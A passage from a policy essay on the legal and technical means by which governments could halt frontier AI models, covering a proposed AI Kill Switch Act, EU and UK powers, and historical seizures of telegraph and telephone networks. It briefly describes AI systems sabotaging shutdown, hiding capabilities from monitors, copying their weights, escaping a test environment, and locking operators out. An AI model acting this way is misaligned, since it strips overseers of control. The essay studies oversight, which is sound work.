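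An injunction, a court order to do or stop doing something, avoids some of these problems. A judge can issue a temporary one within days, and it can apply to training as easily as to a deployed model. Companies must normally obey an injunction until a higher court lifts it, even if it turns out to be mistaken. The Supreme Court confirmed this in *United States v. United Mine Workers* (1947), when it upheld contempt fines against a union that had defied an order to end a strike.

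The government must first show that the developer is breaking a law or is about to. No American law specifically forbids training a dangerous model, so lawyers would have to rely on other grounds, such as a breach of export controls or public nuisance. A bill before Congress would partly fill this gap by letting the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of systems capable of catastrophic harm, according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*.

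An injunction also binds anyone who knowingly helps the defendant defy it. A cloud company that kept a banned training run going could itself be in contempt, so it has a strong reason to disconnect the customer. A developer with its own datacenter and power plant relies on fewer outsiders who could be deterred this way. But the order still binds its employees, and one engineer's unwillingness to go to jail may be enough to stop the run.

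A company can refuse a government demand and the dispute can end before a court decides whether it must comply, as happened with Apple in 2016. The FBI obtained a court order telling Apple to help unlock a dead terrorist's iPhone. Apple refused and challenged the order, but the FBI paid someone else to break into the phone before the court could hear the dispute, according to Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio (2024), in *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*. In a separate case, a judge in New York rejected a similar demand because Congress had chosen not to give the government that authority.

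Apple's position was stronger in one respect than a developer's would be, because the FBI wanted it to write new software, and judges are reluctant to make a company build something it objects to. Stopping a training run would require much less of a company. But the FBI could get what it wanted without Apple's help, whereas a government facing a defiant developer would have to go through whoever controlled the chips, the network or the power.

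### Seizing the building

If nobody obeyed, the government might try to take over the datacenter. The main legal obstacle is *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*, a 1952 Supreme Court decision.

In April 1952, during the Korean War, steelworkers were about to strike. President Truman feared a shortage of weapons and ordered his Commerce Secretary, Charles Sawyer, to seize most of the country's steel mills. Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government. They obeyed under protest and sued. A trial judge ruled against the seizure after three weeks, but an appeals court let it continue until the Supreme Court could decide. On June 2 the Supreme Court ruled against Truman, six to three, and he gave the mills back.

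According to AI for Lawyers' *Trump's December 11, 2025 AI Order*, the Court held that a president may not take such action at home without authority from the Constitution or Congress. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential separate opinion that presidential power is greatest when Congress has authorised an action, uncertain when Congress has not addressed the matter, and weakest when the president acts against Congress's wishes. Congress had considered and rejected giving presidents the power to seize plants in labour disputes, so Truman's power was at its weakest.

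A president who seized a datacenter to stop a training run would have a somewhat better argument if Congress had never voted on the question. But an emergency alone would not be enough, since Truman lost *Youngstown* during a war. The ruling does not rule out seizures that Congress has authorised, such as the wartime takeover of wires and cables, but even an authorised seizure may be too slow. In 1952 the Defense Production Act had its own rules for seizing property, which Truman's lawyers called "much too cumbersome, involved, and time-consuming". Congress has since let those provisions lapse.

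The case is also some evidence against the claim that a government cannot overcome a company that owns all its infrastructure. The largest steelmakers owned ore mines, coal mines and ships as well as mills, yet Truman gained legal control of the mills overnight. The owners defeated him in court rather than by physically resisting. This is only modest evidence about AI, because Truman wanted the mills to keep running under their usual managers. Shutting down a datacenter against its staff's wishes would require people who knew how to do it, and a developer that ran its own site would employ most of them.

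Truman kept the steel mills for eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled against him. In an AI emergency, even an unlawful seizure that lasted a few days could interrupt a training run or give officials time to erase its checkpoints. A court could later return the building and award compensation, but it could not restore deleted weights. Judges would know this and might act faster than they did in 1952.

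### The European Commission's power over models

Article 93 of the EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask the provider of a general-purpose model to restrict the model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Commission can also ask for measures to reduce a risk if its own evaluation has raised serious concerns about harm across the EU. These are formally requests, but under Article 101 the Commission can fine a provider that ignores one. A company with a worldwide turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. The United States lacks this power because Congress has not passed an equivalent law for AI models.

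Under the original Act's timetable, these enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the main duties on new general-purpose models, so they were not yet in force when Anthropic withdrew Fable 5.

The Commission's procedure is slower than Lutnick's but has a much firmer legal basis. Officials may demand documents, evaluate the model and open a "structured dialogue" with the provider before requesting any measure. The Act does not always require that dialogue and sets no minimum length for it, so the Commission could move quickly in an emergency. But a provider willing to pay the fine could leave its model running while the Commission pursued payment.

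Article 93 is also a poor tool for stopping a training run. The Act exempts research and development on a model before its release, and withdrawal and recall make sense only for a model already on the market. If an American developer trained a dangerous model in Texas and never offered it in Europe, a Commission order to withdraw it would have little effect.

Ownership barely affects the Commission's legal power, which applies to the provider of the model wherever its servers are. It can matter for enforcement, since a developer that owns datacenters in Ireland or Spain could lose that property if it does not pay a fine. A developer could obey an order by withdrawing the model from Europe while still running it everywhere else.

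The June order worked in the opposite direction. Lutnick's letter to Anthropic in San Francisco also cut off users in Europe, and some European lawmakers called this an American "kill switch", according to Sobhan. The United States could do this because Anthropic and its executives were within its jurisdiction. European governments had no comparable power over the company and could not keep the models running or have them restored.

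## Whether the law can require a built-in way to shut down

Anthropic was able to switch off two models on the day it received the June 2026 order because it already had the means. No federal law requires developers to have a way to do this, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026). A government could require every frontier developer to build a shutdown capability before an emergency and maintain it. The closest precedent is lawful intercept, which requires communications companies to build in a way for authorities to tap traffic under a warrant or order.

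### What American carriers had to build

By the early 1990s, digital exchanges and mobile phones were making it harder for American police to tap telephones, even with a warrant. Congress responded in 1994 with the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act (CALEA). When an agency has a court order or other lawful authority, a telecommunications carrier must be able to:

- intercept one customer's communications as they happen
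- identify who is communicating with whom
- deliver both to the agency, away from the carrier's premises
- do this unobtrusively and without exposing other customers' communications

Congress left the engineering to the industry, so agencies cannot demand a particular design or veto a new technology. A carrier that follows a published industry standard counts as complying. The government also does not operate the system. An interception on the carrier's premises can begin only with lawful authority and a deliberate step by one of the carrier's employees.

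Congress authorised $500 million to reimburse carriers for modifying equipment they had installed by the start of 1995. Carriers generally pay to modify newer equipment themselves, unless the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) finds that compliance is not reasonably achievable. A court can fine a carrier up to $10,000 for each day of violation.

CALEA shows that a legislature can make private owners build something they did not want, largely at their own expense, and keep it ready for the state to use. But compliance took years. Carriers originally had four, and the FCC extended the main deadline to June 2000 after disputes over the technical standard.

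The precedent is also limited because CALEA is good evidence that intermediaries will maintain a capability for use against somebody else, but much weaker evidence that a company would maintain one for use against itself. A carrier loses almost nothing by tapping the phone of one customer among millions, while a developer that shuts down its own leading model loses revenue and perhaps its market position.

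### The exemption for private networks

CALEA does not apply to "information services", a category that originally covered email and internet access. But in 2005 the FCC extended the law to broadband providers and to internet telephone services that connect to the ordinary telephone network, using a clause that lets it include services that replace a substantial part of local telephone service. Universities and other groups sued, but a federal appeals court upheld the decision 2-1 in 2006, and providers had to comply by May 2007.

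CALEA also exempts equipment that carries communications for private networks, and this exemption matters more for integrated developers. Under the FCC's 2005 decision, a university's internal network remained exempt, but the facilities connecting it to the public internet did not.

Suppose Google sends data between two of its datacenters over fibre that it owns and does not offer to the public. Under the statute's wording, that fibre is probably a private network, so Google would not have to build in a way to tap it. If Google hired a carrier to provide the same connection as a public service, the carrier might have that duty. A chatbot that customers reach over the internet would probably also be exempt, as an information service.

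CALEA does not give anyone the power to disconnect a network, so closing this gap would not by itself help a government halt a model. At most, closing it could help officials spot suspicious transfers between a developer's buildings.

A shutdown law that applied only to companies serving the public would leave a similar exemption, because it would not cover a company that supplied itself. The law could avoid this by applying to any datacenter above a certain size, or to any model trained with more than a certain amount of computation, whoever owned the equipment.

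### Britain's secret notices and the dispute with Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 defines who must help more broadly, covering anyone who controls a telecommunication system in the United Kingdom, even one that does not serve the public. The Home Secretary can give such an operator a technical capability notice, which requires it to maintain the ability to assist with warrants. That can include the ability to remove encryption the operator itself applied.

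A senior judge serving as a Judicial Commissioner must approve each notice. The government must contribute to the cost, and the courts can enforce the notice by injunction. The operator needs permission to reveal that the notice exists. The power is meant to help with surveillance, so a minister could not use it to make a developer build a shutdown switch.

Its best-known use shows how a large company can resist. In January 2025 the Home Office gave Apple a notice seeking access to data protected by Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that encrypts most of a customer's cloud storage so that even Apple cannot read it. According to press reports, the notice applied to customers worldwide. Apple did not build the access. In February it stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain, and it challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints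 about surveillance. In April the tribunal rejected the government's request to keep the basic facts of the case secret.

After the United States intervened, Tulsi Gabbard, the Director of National Intelligence, announced in August 2025 that Britain had agreed to drop its demand for access to Americans' data. By October the press was reporting a second notice, from September, that concerned only British users. Apple said it still could not offer the setting to new customers in Britain.

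Apple controlled the phone's software, the storage service and the encryption, so Britain had no other company it could order to act. But the US government probably protected Apple more than this control did. Britain faces the same problem with American AI developers, whether they rent or own their datacenters.

Apple's response would also have a different effect in a dispute over AI. When Apple withdrew a feature from Britain, its phones kept working and the British government got part of what it wanted, since Apple can read more of the data of customers who lack the feature. If a developer withdrew a dangerous model only from Britain, the model could still harm people there.

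### How intruders used the intercept systems

Vodafone's Greek network used Ericsson exchanges, whose software included functions for lawful wiretapping. Vodafone had not bought the companion system for authorising and recording taps. In 2004 intruders planted software that switched on the dormant functions and sent copies of calls to mobile phones the intruders controlled. They listened to about 100 people, including Prime Minister Kostas Karamanlis. Ericsson discovered the planted software in March 2005 while investigating why some text messages were not arriving.

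Vodafone therefore had a capability that nobody at the company was using or watching. A developer that installed a shutdown switch to satisfy a regulator and then forgot about it would create a similar weakness.

Salt Typhoon, a hacking group that American officials link to the Chinese government, broke into at least nine American telecommunications companies in a campaign that became public in 2024. The hackers stole customers' call records and intercepted the communications of a small number of people, mostly in government or politics. They also copied information about court-ordered surveillance requests, from which a foreign intelligence service could learn which of its agents the FBI was watching. American officials have not shown that the hackers used the wiretap systems to listen to calls, so the Vodafone case is stronger evidence that intruders can operate a built-in capability.

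In January 2025 the FCC responded by ruling that CALEA already required carriers to secure their networks against unlawful access. It withdrew that ruling in November, under new leadership. The law clearly required American carriers to build the intercept systems, but regulators disagreed about how far it required them to protect their networks.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The AI Kill Switch Act, a bill before Congress, would let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass it before he joins the House Democratic leadership in January.

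**Who must comply.** The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would cover AI systems whose developers used more than $100 million of computing, at market prices, to create them. A company would have to comply if it runs such a system or a product containing one, offers it to others through a hosted service or similar means, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of the Department of Homeland Security, would update these definitions every year.

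The duty would not depend on who owns the datacenter. SpaceXAI would have the same obligations at Colossus 2 as Anthropic would on rented chips, so the bill avoids CALEA's problem with private networks. A cloud company that earned enough from selling access to a developer's model might also have to comply. Utilities, network carriers and landlords would not have to, unless they offered such a model themselves. If a developer refused an order, the department would gain no new power to make its electricity supplier or network carrier act.

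Companies would have to build in the ability to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the whole system down. CISA would have 90 days after enactment to issue the rules. It would have to consider requiring milder measures too, such as slowing the system, disabling one capability or moving customers to an earlier version. It would also have to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure.

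Companies can already buy tools that shut down AI agents selectively. Salesforce's MuleSoft sells an "Agent Kill Switch" that can block the credentials of one session, one agent or a whole company account, according to Axios. The switch is useful only while the agent depends on credentials the operator knows about.

The bill does not explicitly require companies to test their shutdown switches before an emergency. It also excuses technical defects that a company corrects within 30 days of discovering them. Thirty days is reasonable for correcting a paperwork error, but it is a long time for a shutdown switch not to work.

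**When the department could act.** The Secretary of Homeland Security could issue an order after determining, in consultation with the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, that a covered incident had occurred. There are four kinds:

- sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one
- unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage
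- concealment by the system of its capabilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

None of these counts if it happens during red-teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke failures in a controlled environment) or other structured testing.

The department could act only after an incident had occurred, not when one was imminent. But only the second kind of incident requires deaths or damage, so officials could act early if a system tried to copy its weights without permission. They would first have to learn about the attempt. Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after becoming aware of it, and their monitoring might miss it. In tests that Anthropic reported for an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic's monitoring missed half of 40 simulated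 attacks in all ten trials and caught only eight every time.

After a shutdown order, the company would have to comply as soon as practicable, warn users where possible, and confirm that it had complied. It would also have to preserve the weights and the system's records, so the order would stop the model without destroying it. The department would then have to verify the shutdown through an audit, data from the system, an on-site inspection or another forensic review. This goes well beyond the sworn statements the FTC relied on in its deletion cases. Inspection matters most where the developer owns the site and holds all the records.

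**How a company could appeal.** The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the order would stay in force in the meantime. If the Secretary did not respond within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill does not expressly bar that court from suspending the order while it considers the case, so the company might get its model back before a final ruling.

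**Penalties for refusal.** The department could fine a company up to $2 million a day for most violations and up to $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, after notice and an opportunity for a hearing. The $20 million fine would be about 11% of Anthropic's daily revenue, which averaged about $185 million in the third quarter of 2026 ($17 billion in total). It would be nearly 15 times the daily revenue from the covered system of a company that only just met the $500 million threshold, which would be about $1.4 million.

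A fine of 11% of revenue would still hurt Anthropic, which made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter. At $20 million a day, a quarter's fines would total $1.84 billion and more than quadruple the loss. But a developer might decide to pay if it expected to earn much more than the fine from its model, or thought that stopping would let a rival overtake it. The stronger threat is probably that the bill lets the Attorney General sue, which could lead to an injunction.

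### Which cases the bill would reach

Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to the June dispute over Anthropic's models and the July intrusion at Hugging Face, but it does not clearly fit either. The table applies the bill's wording to those two incidents and three other cases.

| Case | Could the department order a halt? |
|---|---|
| Fable 5 after Amazon's researchers got around its safeguards | Probably not. The researchers were testing the model, and it had not caused large losses or escaped control. |
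| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Unclear. The breach began in a structured test and involved an unreleased model. |
| A frontier training run | Probably not. The required capabilities concern inference and access, not training. |
| The modified agent in the Brown University scenario | Probably not. The firm that runs it is too small and does not offer it to others. |
| Kimi K3 running on a stranger's server | Not in practice. The developer cannot stop a copy it does not control. |

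How the bill applies to the Hugging Face case depends largely on how a court would interpret two definitions. Broadband Breakfast notes that the bill excludes structured testing, and reads the bill as covering only systems that a company offers to others. But red-teaming must take place "in a controlled environment", and OpenAI's agents had left theirs. And the condition about offering a system to others is in the definition of a covered company, not of a covered system. The department could therefore argue that once a company sells one large model, it must be able to stop its unreleased models too.

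Congress could remove the doubt by covering models that developers use internally. Otherwise the bill may have a gap like CALEA's exemption for private networks, and a developer could avoid the duty by keeping its most dangerous model for its own use. Congress would also need to cover training explicitly if it wanted officials to be able to stop a training run before anyone could use the model.

### California and Britain

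In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers, before training a large model, to put in place a way to shut it down. It would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a customer was using to train or run a model. The state could then have turned to an outside company for a shutdown when a developer rented its chips, but not when it owned them.

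Newsom revived parts of the idea in an executive order on September 18, 2026, according to Kuang (2026), in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*. The order asked for recommendations, including on how companies and the state could stop dangerous models, but it did not give California a power to shut anything down.

The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarises recommendations released on November 18. Companies would have to develop verified protocols for shutting down their models, and the state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. Independent testing would cover training as well as deployment, and the state could limit the use of AI systems to develop their successors.

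Lost Coast Outpost's *Newsom Touts an AI Kill Switch to Halt Dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic Releases* (2026) describes the shutdown power as a backup if a company refuses to contain its system. Developers of large systems would have to demonstrate that they could shut down their models, which would fill the main technical gap in the federal bill. They would also have to report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. These proposals are not yet law. Legislators can introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to work with them on "real shutdown authority".

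A state has good leverage over companies based there but much less over infrastructure elsewhere. California could order Anthropic's executives in San Francisco to stop a model running in Indiana, but if they refused, the state would struggle to make an Indiana datacenter or utility enforce the order. Congress might also override California's rules. Broadband Breakfast reports that the original version of the FRONTIER Act, a rival federal bill, would bar states from adding obligations on transparency, audits and incident reporting. According to a later summary from one of its sponsors, the bill would instead preserve state laws that give more protection.

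Britain's Labour government promised in 2024 to seek legislation on the most powerful AI models, but it had not introduced such a bill by the end of 2025. The nearest proposal was the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, introduced in November 2025. As introduced, it covered datacenters of at least 1 MW, or at least 10 MW if a company ran the site only for its own use. It let ministers direct the operators of these datacenters to act against a threat to national security.

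The bill explicitly included datacenters that companies run for their own use, so owning the site would not exempt a developer. The maximum fine for ignoring a direction was much larger than in the American proposal, at £17 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. A company with $68 billion in annual revenue, four times Anthropic's third-quarter figure, could be fined up to $6.8 billion. The American fine would take 340 days to reach that amount.

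But the British bill was about threats to the security of networks and computer systems, such as cyberattacks. If an AI system had taken over a datacenter's computers, a minister might be able to direct the operator to disconnect them. It would be much harder to use the bill against a developer-approved training run in an otherwise secure datacenter.

### A target for attackers

Six days after Lieu introduced his bill, the *Washington Examiner* published an attack on it, *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026). The article argues that a switch would not solve the problem and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. It describes a hypothetical rogue AI that has changed the passwords on its own servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. It calls for regulators to concentrate on testing, secure design and resilience.

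The Vodafone case gives this objection some support, since intruders took over a capability that existed for lawful use. Misuse of a shutdown switch would be harder to hide than a wiretap, because customers would notice within minutes that a model had stopped. Its owner could then restart it, unless the attacker had destroyed the weights. But even a short outage could be serious if a hospital or an electricity grid depended on the model, and a criminal could demand money not to cause another.

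How much a law increased this risk would depend on who operated the switch. Developers can already turn off their own models, so requiring them to keep that ability secure and working need not create a new way in for attackers, but a remote control in a government office would. *An AI 'Kill Switch'*, published by ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, argues that governments need their own switches because a regulator might have to stop several companies at once. An attacker who captured such a system could do the same.

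A shutdown law could borrow a compromise from CALEA, which requires a carrier's employee to activate each interception. The government would issue an authenticated order, and the developer's staff would carry it out. That would protect against a hacker in a government network but not against a developer that refused, and it would be too slow for some emergencies. A government that worried most about refusal might place a second switch with an outside company, such as the site's electricity supplier, but a developer that owns its power, cables and datacenters may not rely on any such company.

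Chips that stop working unless a regulator renews their licence would avoid that problem, but they would also be a bigger target. A flaw shared by every advanced chip could stop a whole industry's models, rather than just those of the one developer whose switch was attacked. Slashdot carried a warning that criminals might try to exploit such chips.

The scenario of the locked-out staff is a better argument against shutdown commands that depend on passwords than against having a switch at all. Such a command is useless if the AI system controls the passwords, but a separate physical control over the servers' power or network would still work, as long as the system could not reach it. TechRound's *Should Governments Have The Power To Switch Off The World’s Most Powerful* calls a legal kill switch without the technical infrastructure "a declaration rather than a control". Lieu's bill leaves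 CISA to decide how much of that infrastructure to require.

### A tool for political abuse

Charles (2026), in *Skynet Panic or Power Grab?*, raises the objection that the government could shut down AI "on a whim". The concern has some basis, since one judge found that the Pentagon had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic. An administration that wanted to punish a developer could do far more damage by stopping its main product than by cancelling its military contracts.

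The bill's definitions leave room for such abuse. AI systems often do things their developers did not intend, and the department could try to describe a minor case of this as a loss-of-control scenario. The officials who decide whether an incident has occurred would serve in the same administration as the department. Klaassen and Frazier (2026) warn in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* that lawmakers have left it dangerously unclear who would use a kill switch, what it would shut off and when that would be justified.

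Lieu's bill does require any order to be proportionate to the incident, and it requires the Secretary to explain the order to Congress and allows a court to review it. Supporters can also reply that the government already shuts models down without these limits. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarises Rozenshtein's argument that the June order revealed that the federal government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for using it. A statute with defined triggers and court review would be better than a private letter about exports.

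That reply is weaker because the bill would leave export controls untouched. An administration that could not show a covered incident could still send another letter like Lutnick's. To prevent that, Congress would also have to restrict this use of export law.

The law could also follow Britain's example and require a judge to approve an order before it took effect. A judge on call could review an urgent request within hours, and in the most extreme cases the law could let officials act first if they sought approval soon afterwards. Officials would need that exception if a model were already copying itself, but a dishonest official would be most tempted to claim that this was happening.

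## What wartime and emergency communications powers achieved

Congress has not yet passed a shutdown law for AI, but governments have cut, seized and blocked privately owned communications networks for more than a century. Private ownership rarely stopped them. Of the companies described here, Western Union, the American telegraph company, resisted most effectively. It beat the US government in two courts but still could not land its cable nearly two years after the dispute began. In the two American takeovers of 1918, however, officials wanted to keep the networks running, which is a different task from halting a model.

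| Case | Legal basis | Means | Time taken | Owner's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German cables, 1914 | The law of war | A ship cut them | Hours | None possible |
| American telephones and telegraphs, 1918 | Resolution of Congress | The Post Office took control | 15 days after the resolution | AT&T cooperated |
| Commercial Cable, 1918 | The same resolution | The Post Office took control, then replaced the managers | Two weeks to take control, four more months to remove all the managers | Disobeyed and sued |
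| Miami cable, 1920 | The president's disputed executive power | Warships | Days | Fought in court and tried another route |
| Egypt's internet, 2011 | Telecommunications law | Orders to operators | Minutes for the main providers | Nearly all complied |

### Britain cuts Germany's cables

In 1912 the Committee of Imperial Defence, which planned British strategy, decided that Britain should cut Germany's undersea telegraph cables as soon as a war began, and it issued a secret standing order to do so, according to a history published by the U.S. Department of Defense. Britain declared war on August 4, 1914, and its cable ship *Alert* cut the cables the next day, according to *CS Alert* (Ashdown, 2021). The ship sailed at 1:52 a.m. and reached its first target at 3:15, according to the BBC's *How Britain pioneered cable-cutting in World War One*. A few hours later the crew had severed almost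 all of Germany's external communications. Within days the British returned and hauled several thousand feet of cable aboard, which made repairs much harder.

Britain did not need permission to cut undersea cables in wartime, because an 1884 treaty protected them only in peacetime. The cables' owners could not send a repair ship into waters that the Royal Navy controlled.

Of these cases, this one comes closest to a government stopping an unwilling owner and keeping it stopped. Britain planned the operation for two years and carried it out in one night. But it was attacking an enemy, so it didn't have to worry about lawsuits or about protecting customers of its own. An American president trying to stop a developer in Texas would have to worry about both.

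Germany also found other routes. It moved much of its traffic to a powerful radio station at Nauen, near Berlin, whose signals the British could intercept, according to the Naval Submarine League. In 1917 it sent the Zimmermann telegram, which proposed an alliance with Mexico, over an American diplomatic line. Britain benefited from these routes because it could read the messages. A government trying to contain an AI model would gain much less from seeing the weights sent out over a route it had failed to close.

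### The United States takes over its telephones

The American takeover of 1918 was much larger. The telephone companies' physical property was worth about $1.6 billion, of which AT&T's Bell System accounted for $1.2 billion, according to a statement by Postmaster General Albert Burleson in *Government Assumption of Control over Telegraph, Telephone, and Cable Systems*. The Bell System was also vertically integrated, since AT&T controlled most of the country's local exchanges, the long-distance lines connecting them, and Western Electric, which made the equipment.

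The government acted quickly, according to Janson and Yoo's *The Wires Go to War* (2013). Supporters introduced a resolution in Congress on June 27, 1918, the House passed it by 222 votes to 4, and President Wilson signed it on July 16. It let him take over any telegraph, telephone, marine cable or radio system "whenever he shall deem it necessary for the national security or defense", if he paid just compensation. The power would end with the peace treaty.

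Wilson had assured Congress that he would use the power only if telegraph workers went on strike. He used it six days after signing the resolution, with no strike under way. His proclamation put every telephone and telegraph system in the country under Burleson's control from midnight on July 31. The takeover came five weeks after the resolution was introduced.

AT&T's president, Theodore Vail, told two colleagues on the way to meet Burleson that he had never felt so helpless. He then promised the company's full support. On compensation, he told Burleson, "You fix it, and I'll be satisfied." Burleson set generous terms, under which the government kept up AT&T's dividend of eight dollars a share, paid its taxes and covered any operating losses.

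Integration did not protect AT&T or even slow the government down. But the case is weak evidence of what would happen if a company refused, because AT&T kept its profits without the risk. It also kept its managers. The Post Office had nobody who could run a telephone network, so on August 1 Burleson told all officers and employees to continue their duties and report to the same people as before. By the end of the year he had handed operations to a board made up entirely of industry executives.

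South Dakota, rather than AT&T, challenged the takeover of the telephones. It sued the telephone companies for charging the rates Burleson had set instead of the state's lower ones, and lost in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Dakota Central Telephone Co. v. South Dakota* (1919). The Court held that Congress could give the president this authority under its war power. Opponents had argued that conditions in July 1918 did not justify a takeover and that Wilson had improper motives. The Court replied that even if he had abused his discretion, judges had no power to correct the abuse.

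If Congress gave a president a similar power over datacenters, a developer would therefore struggle to argue in court that there was no real emergency. Congress might hesitate to grant that power, given that Wilson broke his assurance. Burleson had wanted the government to own the telephones since well before the war, and he used his year in charge to approve 34 mergers between competing telephone companies.

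### The cable company that refused

Wilson took control of the undersea cables by a proclamation dated November 2, 1918. Burleson's department seized the Commercial Cable Company's cables on November 16, five days after the armistice. Burleson wanted to run them together with the cables of Western Union, the company's main rival. Clarence Mackay, Commercial Cable's president, refused to connect the two systems.

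In December Burleson put Newcomb Carlton, the president of Western Union, in charge of all American marine cables. He barred Mackay and two colleagues from any part in running them, according to a newspaper report of the time, *Carlton Heads Cable Systems*. When Mackay's company kept resisting, Burleson removed its remaining officers and directors on March 19, 1919, and put an executive from the independent telephone companies in charge.

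Burleson could do this because other people in the industry knew how to run a cable company. Similarly, a government facing a defiant AI developer could bring in engineers from a cloud company or another developer, although this would give them access to a competitor's secrets.

Management did not fully change until about four months after the seizure. A developer that resisted for that long could finish a training run the length of GPT-4's. But Burleson was merging two businesses rather than dealing with an emergency, and he would probably have moved faster in an emergency.

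Mackay's company also sued, arguing that the government did not need the cables because the fighting was over and the company was already providing the best service they could give. Judge Learned Hand dismissed the case in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Same* (1919). He wrote that the war would legally last until a peace treaty, and that the president might need the cables to negotiate one. More importantly, Congress had set only one condition for a seizure, that the president himself conclude it was needed. Hand conceded that the company's allegations would have been enough to begin a case if judges had been allowed to examine that need. He also held that the company could seek fair payment from the Court of Claims, which heard claims for money against the government.

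The company appealed to the Supreme Court, which heard the case in March. At the end of April, Burleson ordered the cables returned to their owners, as the Southland Times' *American Cables* (1919) reported. The company got back its cables and the revenue they had earned, but it still wanted a judgment because it feared another seizure. Chief Justice Edward White (1919), in *Commercial Cable Co. v. Burleson*, ruled that there was nothing left to decide and set aside the lower court's decision. The government had held the network against the company's will for more than five months, and the Supreme Court never decided whether the seizure was lawful.

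### Warships off Miami

In 1920 Western Union wanted to lay a cable from Miami to Barbados, where it would join a British company's line to Brazil. The British company's monopoly in Brazil kept American cables out. Secretary of State Bainbridge Colby told President Wilson that American businesses also complained that the company delayed their messages and revealed the contents to help British interests. Wilson refused permission to land the cable.

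Western Union had chartered a British cable ship, the *Colonia*, and went ahead without a permit. PK Porthcurno, a telegraph museum in Cornwall, describes what followed in *Colonia vs the U.S. Navy*. The ship left Hampton Roads in Virginia for Miami on August 2. The next day, the British embassy told the captain to suspend the work. The US Navy sent four destroyers, or five according to the Dominion's *Blocking a Cable* (1920), and on August 6 American officers and a British vice-consul boarded the ship. They told the captain to anchor outside American waters and warned him that the Navy had authority to use force, and he complied.

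The Navy could not stop the *Colonia* from laying cable outside American waters, so the ship left the end of the cable on a buoy a little more than three nautical miles from Miami Beach and laid the rest towards Barbados. To get around the blockade, Western Union then planned to splice one of its three existing cables from Key West to Cuba into the unfinished line. The government revoked the permit for one of the Cuban cables and asked a court to forbid both the landing at Miami and the use of the Cuban route for Brazilian messages.

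Because Western Union depended on a foreign ship, Washington could also apply pressure through the British embassy. This slightly supports the argument that intermediaries help the state, though the destroyers would probably have kept an American ship away from the beach too.

In February 1921, Judge Augustus Hand (1921) denied the government's request for an injunction in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co*. He wrote that Congress could regulate foreign cables, but its failure to do so did not give the power to the president. If a president could block a cable without a law, he reasoned, he could also block imports of silk or steel because they might lower wages. The U.S. Court of Appeals for the Second Circuit agreed in *United States v. Western Union Telegraph Co* (1921) and ordered the lower court to dismiss the government's case.

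The Supreme Court later reversed these rulings with the consent of both sides, but they still show how much a president's power depends on Congress. When Wilson took over a whole industry under a congressional resolution, the courts would not examine his reasons, but two courts ruled against him when he stopped a single cable without one. The Supreme Court likewise ruled against President Truman in *Youngstown*, after he seized the steel mills without Congress's authorization.

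Augustus Hand allowed an exception. The president could repel a force that approached the country with apparent hostile intent, even if Congress had not declared war, and the courts would probably let him judge the danger. The president might also seize cables within an area of military operations. A president who disconnected a datacenter during a severe AI-driven cyberattack would no doubt rely on this kind of argument. That argument would be much harder to apply to a training run that had not yet harmed anyone.

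Congress filled the gap on May 27, 1921, with the Cable Landing License Act. Nobody may land or operate a cable between the United States and a foreign country without a written licence. The president can refuse or revoke a licence to protect American interests or security, or to win landing rights for American companies abroad. The president can also attach conditions, which today cover much more than the landing. Courts can order a company to remove an unlicensed cable. Anyone who knowingly breaks the law faces up to a $5,000 fine, a year in prison or both.

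Despite Western Union's victories, the government was still refusing in July 1922 to let the company land its cable until certain conditions were met, according to a telegram published by the U.S. Department of State. Charles Evans Hughes, the Secretary of State who sent the telegram, had argued Commercial Cable's case against the government in the Supreme Court three years earlier.

The Navy's job was easier than halting an AI model would be. It had to keep an unfinished cable off a beach, and Western Union could not copy the cable and land it elsewhere. The nearest equivalent in AI is stopping a developer from opening a new datacenter.

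### Section 706 of the Communications Act

The president's power over the telephones expired after the First World War. The current emergency power over communications is section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934 (47 U.S.C. 606). At first, it let the president close or take over only radio equipment. In June 1941, six months before the United States entered the Second World War, the U.S. Department of Justice (1941) advised that President Roosevelt could already take over radio stations. Congress extended the power to telephone and telegraph lines in January 1942, seven weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor.

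The rules for radio and wire still differ:

| | Radio | Wire |
|---|---|---|
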